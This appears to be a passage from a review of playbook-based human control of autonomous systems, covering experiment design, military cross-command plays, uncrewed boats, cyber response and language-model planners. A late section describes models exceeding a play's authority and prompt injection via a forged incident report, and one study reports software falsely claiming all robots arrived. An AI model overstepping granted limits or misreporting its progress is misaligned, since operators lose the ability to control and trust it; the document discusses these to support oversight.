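The main obstacle is the number of participants. Each person can be surprised only once, so the researchers would need a separate group for every combination of control method and problem. Suppose 70 per cent of one group notice the problem in time and 50 per cent of another do. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the number needed in each group is approximately:

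7.85 × [(0.7 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.5)] ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 91

Testing three control methods on two problems would take six groups of 91, or 546 people. If the true figures were 80 and 40 per cent, 20 people per group, or 120 in total, would be enough. The MUSIM experiment with pairs of operators had 12 participants, and the IMPACT comparison had eight.

A study is unlikely to recruit 546 military drone pilots for several weeks, so trained novices could take part in the large experiment while a smaller group of experienced pilots answered the awareness questions over many missions. The pilot group could be much smaller because freezes, unlike surprises, can be repeated with the same person. Testing pilots would also help show whether the results from the laboratory studies and the nuclear simulator conflict because their participants differed in expertise.

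The awareness questions would also help designers decide what to fix. If play users knew less than manual users about where the drones were and what the drones would do next, better displays or more frequent checks would be worth testing. If play users knew just as much and still lost the truck, training them in when to abandon a play would be more useful.

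## Which new domains playbook control could transfer to

Nearly all the evidence on playbook control comes from directing vehicles, most of them simulated. In 2002, Miller and colleagues wrote that much of their approach would apply equally well to uncrewed vehicles in the air, on the ground, at sea or in space. Extending playbook control to a joint military headquarters or a computer network is a bigger step, because some of what made plays workable for drones may be missing there.

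### What the method assumes

The earlier cases relied on six conditions, each of which can fail in a new setting:

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Tasks recur and have agreed names | Each job is new, or two units use one name for different work |
| The operator and the software share a task model | The software's definition of a task differs from the operator's |
| The software can complete a plan and report when it can't | The model omits a constraint, so an impossible plan passes the check |
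| The operator can observe progress | Reports arrive late, or cover something other than what the operator asked for |
| The operator has time to intervene | The action finishes before anyone has read the alert |
| The software stays within its authority | It takes a step that the play doesn't allow |

The conditions depend on each other. An operator with 20 seconds to stop a robot has no real chance of doing so if the robot's reported position is half a minute old, as some reported positions were at Fort Campbell.

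Poor training and procedures can also leave these conditions unmet. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) discusses the US Army's Patriot missile system, which has a history of firing on friendly forces. After an investigation, the Army admitted that training standards were missing, procedures for autonomous operation were unclear and operators commonly lost awareness of aircraft tracks. A playbook would not have helped much unless someone had first settled what the system could do alone and trained the crews.

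Tsamados and colleagues also examine a proposal to specify the circumstances in which a system should operate and bring in a person when those circumstances no longer hold. This resembles storing a play's assumptions along with its steps. They object that complex environments contain too many unknown and changing states for anyone to list. Playbook control should therefore transfer most easily to work in environments that vary within known limits.

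### Military operations that cross commands

Suppose a navy captain calls a play named "Protect Convoy", which uses the captain's own uncrewed boats, an air force drone, satellite pictures and a cyber team that defends the port's network. The play has to define both meanings of "protect", because the word may mean patrols to the captain and blocked network traffic to the cyber team. Armed forces practise recurring tasks under agreed names, so the first condition otherwise looks easy to meet.

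Ownership is harder because someone has to write the play, someone has to be able to call it or stop it, and each command has to release its own equipment. In the drone experiments, one person or one small team held nearly all of these powers. Here, the air commander might withdraw the drone for an urgent job, and the software might fill the gap with a two-hour-old satellite picture. The plan would still count as feasible if nobody had specified how fresh the pictures must be, and the captain might go on believing that the convoy had cover.

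One workable arrangement would give the captain the power to call, change and stop the play, while each command kept a veto over its own equipment. Miller's proposal to set authority separately for each resource would allow this. The drawback is delay. If four commands each approve a request in time on 90 per cent of occasions, and do so independently, the chance that all four approve in time is:

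0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, or about two in three

Commands could avoid some of the delay by lending equipment for a fixed period before the operation starts. Frost and colleagues wanted to study a similar arrangement for teammates using IMPACT. The play would also need a rule for telling the captain when a lender takes equipment back.

The National Academies committee noted that multi-domain operations may involve several AI systems at different levels of automation. It wanted research on the effort of keeping track of them and on unexpected behaviour that arises when they depend on each other. Grouping such systems under a single cross-command play could make their different levels of automation harder to see. For example, the captain may be able to veto the boats' next move but only learn afterwards what the network defences have done.

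*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR-SKY, a test bed for studying adaptive autonomy that is meant eventually to cover air, land and sea. In a pilot study of a simulated strike mission in a single fighter aircraft, average performance rose from 64 per cent without assistance to 81 per cent with an autopilot, and to 89 per cent when an AI recommended moments for the autopilot to take over. Rated workload fell slightly.

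In each of two rounds, the unassisted flight came first and the AI-assisted flight last, with the same mission scenario throughout, so practice may explain part of the gain. The reported figure from the SART questionnaire is for the complexity of the situation, not awareness of it. The flights also involved only one pilot in one aircraft, so no one had to request anything from another command.

### Uncrewed naval vessels

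Naval vessels are much closer to how playbook control has already been used. IMPACT's operators directed simulated boats with plays, and the same jobs, such as patrolling an area or investigating a contact, come up repeatedly.

van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, asked naval experts about ways of delegating to a fleet of uncrewed boats. They adapted an eight-level NASA scale, three levels of which matter here:

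| Level | Who chooses the action | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Task delegation | The software ranks possible tasks and the operator selects one | The software carries out its own proposal when time runs out |
| Play delegation | The operator sets goals and limits, and the software selects a play from a fixed set | The play starts when the time for a veto runs out |
| Goal delegation | The operator sets goals, and the software generates tasks and picks the best | The task has already started, and the operator can only interrupt it |

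"Play delegation" on this scale gives the operator less control than playbook control usually does. The software chooses the play and the operator can object, whereas an operator who calls "Route Recon" chooses the play.

The researchers built one interface for task delegation and one for goal delegation. Two experts in naval operations evaluated both in a scenario that went from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither level was better in every situation, so the researchers designed a mixed pattern, which two other experts evaluated.

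The mixed pattern divides a decision into four stages: observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. If an unknown boat approaches, the software gathers and filters the sensor data, suggests what the boat might be and explains why. It then ranks possible responses. The operator can look at the unfiltered data, reject the ranking or create a different response. The software may act on its own to steer a vessel clear of another, but it needs approval for anything that could escalate the encounter.

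According to the abstract, the experts confirmed that mixed patterns best reflect operational, regulatory and technological realities. According to the conclusion, however, nobody has fully evaluated the claims for the mixed pattern. The study provides useful feedback on a design, but with only four experts and no performance test, it can't show whether the pattern keeps operators aware. It also leaves out the play level, which sits between the two levels that the first pair of experts compared.

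The design is also inconsistent about human approval, which matters for any playbook. Under the mixed pattern, the software carries out safety-critical actions only after a human approves them, but a more detailed description of the interaction also lets such an action go ahead when a visible countdown expires. The software would then act even if the operator was looking at another screen and had not approved the response. For an action such as a warning shot, the designers would need to remove the countdown.

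van Tuijn and colleagues list confusion about who is in control among the disadvantages of the mixed pattern, along with over-reliance on the software's early interpretation. The first is the mode error that the Air Force laboratory found when it mixed levels of automation. A named play might reduce it, if "Investigate Contact" always left the same decisions to the operator.

### Responding to a cyber attack

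Cyber security teams already use the word "playbook", but usually for a written checklist or a script for one type of incident. If an employee's password appears to be stolen, a script might disable the account, end its open sessions and disconnect the employee's laptop from the network, and it does this the same way each time.

An adjustable play would state the goal of containing the stolen account and leave some choices to the analyst, who could restrict the account instead of disabling it, or require that a particular server stay online. The software would work out the remaining steps and report if the requirement made containment impossible. In a hospital, this could prevent a script from locking out the only doctor on call. Many existing scripts could probably be starting points for such plays, since they already list the tasks in order.

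Progress is harder to observe than it is with drones. An intruder who controls a computer may also control its reports, so a message that the computer is clean could come from the intruder's software. The play would need evidence from another source, such as the network equipment the computer connects through.

Time is the other obstacle. The National Academies committee gave cyber security as an example of work in which an AI system may have to act without waiting for a person, and thought transparency would be particularly important there. A countdown with a veto keeps a person only nominally involved if proposals come too quickly. Suppose an analyst needs 20 seconds to judge each proposal. If the software makes ten a minute, the analyst can judge only three, and the other seven go ahead unread.

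Analysts would use their time better by setting the software's limits before an attack. They could authorise it to isolate ordinary laptops at once, because reconnecting them is easy, but require approval before it shuts down a hospital's patient records. The software would then start the play itself when it detected an intrusion, which makes this part of the system adaptive. The analyst on duty would join partway through, under limits somebody else had set, perhaps months earlier, and would need to see quickly what the software had done and what it was still allowed to do.

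An experiment could test whether adjustable plays would work better than scripts. Researchers could give analysts one or the other, stage attacks that fit the standard response and attacks that don't, and record how long it takes to contain the intruder and how many services analysts shut down needlessly.

### Language models that interpret or write plays

In 2022 the National Academies committee wrote that developers had not yet combined plays with advanced AI based on deep learning. Interest in directing robots by speech is older than today's language models. The US Army's Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface, described in Maritime Magazines' *Team Players*, used statistical classifiers to infer a soldier's intent. Since the committee's report, researchers have built several systems in which a language model turns an order into a structured plan that other software can check.

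A language model can match an order to tasks that designers have already defined, or it can write a new sequence of actions. Matching makes the machine's behavior easier to predict. An operator who says "watch that road" and gets "Route Recon" knows what to expect, but no one has seen a newly written sequence before.

*OrbitTAMP* (2026) limits what a language model does when planning a meeting between two spacecraft. Its prompt tells the model to extract only what the operator has stated, leave other fields blank and not complete the mission. If the result fails a check, the system sends the problem back to the model for another attempt. The approach resembles the 2002 mission planner, which kept the operator's instructions distinct from the software's additions.

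*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) lets the model do more, turning speech or text into a behaviour tree, a branching set of instructions for when a robot should do what. The model can arrange actions in new ways but must take them from a fixed list, and a parser rejects anything else. Before further training, and without examples in the prompt, none of one model's trees passed the parser. After training on 2,063 artificial examples, 72 per cent passed in a test of 50 commands, and adding two examples to the prompt raised this to 98 per cent.

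A robot can run any tree that passes the parser, but Majeed and Majid make clear that the tree may not do what the operator wanted. For example, a command to avoid an obstacle and turn green could produce a valid tree that turns the robot green and then drives it into the obstacle.

*Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) reports mistakes of this kind with 20 simulated robots. In an offline test, five models running on a local computer produced acceptable plans in 70.0 to 87.3 per cent of attempts. Forcing the answer into a strict format did not reliably help, and the best model's score fell from 87.3 to 19.1 per cent.

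A playbook designer can learn more from the individual failures. In one run, an operator asked for a column of robots, and the model gave offsets for a line abreast. The plan passed the structural check, the robots formed the wrong shape, and the route planner then could not find a path for that formation. In another run, a component reported that all agents had arrived while one of the requested robots was still at its starting position. Replanning had dropped that robot from the list, so the report covered only the robots that remained on it.

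All 18 simulated missions in the main series succeeded, but the series leaves out two failures, so it can't give a success rate. Two of the five original runs in one group stalled with one task unfinished, and the researchers replaced them with successful repeats after changing the software.

### Tests with operators

None of those results shows how people work with a language model that plans for them. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), ten drone operators carried out simulated rescue missions with three drones. Each operator used four methods in ten scenarios, for 400 trials in all.

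| Method | Successful missions | Average time | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the code | 87% | 1,295 s | 71.2 |
| Basic language model | 11% | 393 s | 68.5 |
| Full system, no operator check | 62% | 387 s | 42.8 |
| Full system with operator check | 94% | 463 s | 28.3 |

The comparison with manual control favours the language model, because the operators had to write and debug Python programs during a rescue. A fairer comparison would have operators call plays from a menu. Workload fell by about 60 per cent, not the 42.9 per cent given in the abstract, which is the difference in points.

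The operator's check made the greatest difference to the full system, raising its success rate by 32 percentage points. Without the check, 38 per cent of missions failed, half of them in wind zones that appeared after the mission began. An operator could learn of these zones from a weather warning, but the software's stored knowledge did not include them, so part of the benefit may have come from extra information rather than better judgement.

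Ji and colleagues describe the check as a small extra burden, yet their figures show lower workload with it. Perhaps watching an uncorrected plan fail was more frustrating than fixing it. The check added 76 seconds to the average mission. That delay is minor in a search for survivors, but it would rule out the same procedure for a fast cyber attack.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) constrained the language model more tightly in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*. They wrote the mission's rules in temporal logic, such as a rule that casualties come before large fires. The software worked out which task sequences the rules permitted, and the language model then proposed steps for each task. This is close to a shared task model in which the language model fills in the lower levels. The system completed 96 per cent of tasks in simulation,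 compared with 76 per cent for the best alternative.

In tests with 18 volunteers, three of whom had professional experience, the average number of interventions fell from 3.49 to 0.79. The abstract reports a 49 per cent fall in "physiological stress", but in the body of the paper that figure is the fall in workload ratings, and stress fell by about 11 per cent. Operators can still be busy with fewer interventions. In the largest simulation, with 40 robots, one operator made 140 inputs in 11 minutes, or one every 4.7 seconds, which leaves little time to think about whether a plan is right.

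Removing human verification lowered the average quality of plans from 9.8 to 5.9 and the number of completed tasks from 97.6 to 57.4. Both studies support keeping a person in the process, but success rates and workload ratings don't measure whether that person would catch a plausible mistake, such as the line abreast that Tuzov and colleagues recorded. Rovira's battlefield experiment suggests that people get worse at catching mistakes as the advice gets more reliable, so a system that is right 94 per cent of the time may be harder to check than one that is right 62 per cent of the time.

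### Automation that exceeds its authority

Playbook control assumes that the subordinate will stay within the limits of a play. That was reasonable for a route planner, which can only plan routes. A general-purpose AI model may have many more tools, and Tsamados and colleagues warn that the behaviour of such models is hard to predict.

Designers should therefore not rely on an instruction alone to keep a model within the limits of a play. Other software should enforce those limits, as the parser does in *CommandSwarm*. In a cyber play, for example, the model could have credentials that let it isolate laptops but not delete files.

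Even with outside enforcement, a model with permission to isolate laptops can isolate the wrong one. Text from outside can also mislead it. For example, a forged incident report might lead it to call a legitimate play at the wrong time. Tsamados and colleagues list prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, among the weaknesses of such systems. The Australian Army Research Centre also warns that rapidly adopting untested AI raises cyber security concerns.

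### Three other uses for plays

The National Academies committee proposed three ways to extend plays beyond control. The first is to use them for training before a mission and debriefing after it. A team could rehearse "Route Recon" and agree on when to abandon it, then compare what happened with what the play specified. Tuzov and colleagues recommend a form of reporting that would suit this, with separate lists of the robots the operator requested, those the plan included, those it skipped and those that arrived. If the operator requested four robots, the plan included three and all three arrived, the debriefing would start with why the plan left one out.

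The second is to track changes in systems that learn. Tsamados and colleagues point out that providers and users regularly update large AI models, so an operator may come back to a system that behaves differently. A notice organised by play could show that "Route Recon" now flies lower and "Surveillance" is unchanged, which is more useful than a new version number.

In *GUIDE* (2026), a language model controls a spacecraft by following a written "playbook" that changes with experience. Its entries are rules that shape the model's decisions, not plays that an operator calls. Because the rules are text, a person could list the ones that had changed. But a small change of wording might alter the spacecraft's behaviour a great deal or not at all, so engineers would also have to run the old and new versions through the same scenarios and compare the results for each play.

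The third extension is communication about intent. An operator who calls "Route Recon" doesn't tell the software that the purpose is to keep the truck in sight. Current systems record part of the information needed. Ji and colleagues' software extracts the task type, target, priority, location and any constraints from an operator's speech, and the purpose would be an additional entry.

Stating a play's purpose also makes its limits less clear. If the drones may leave the road to follow the truck, they can make up for a badly chosen play, but the operator can no longer assume that a drone leaving the road means trouble. The software could instead propose the change and wait for approval, as long as the truck would still be in view when the operator answered.
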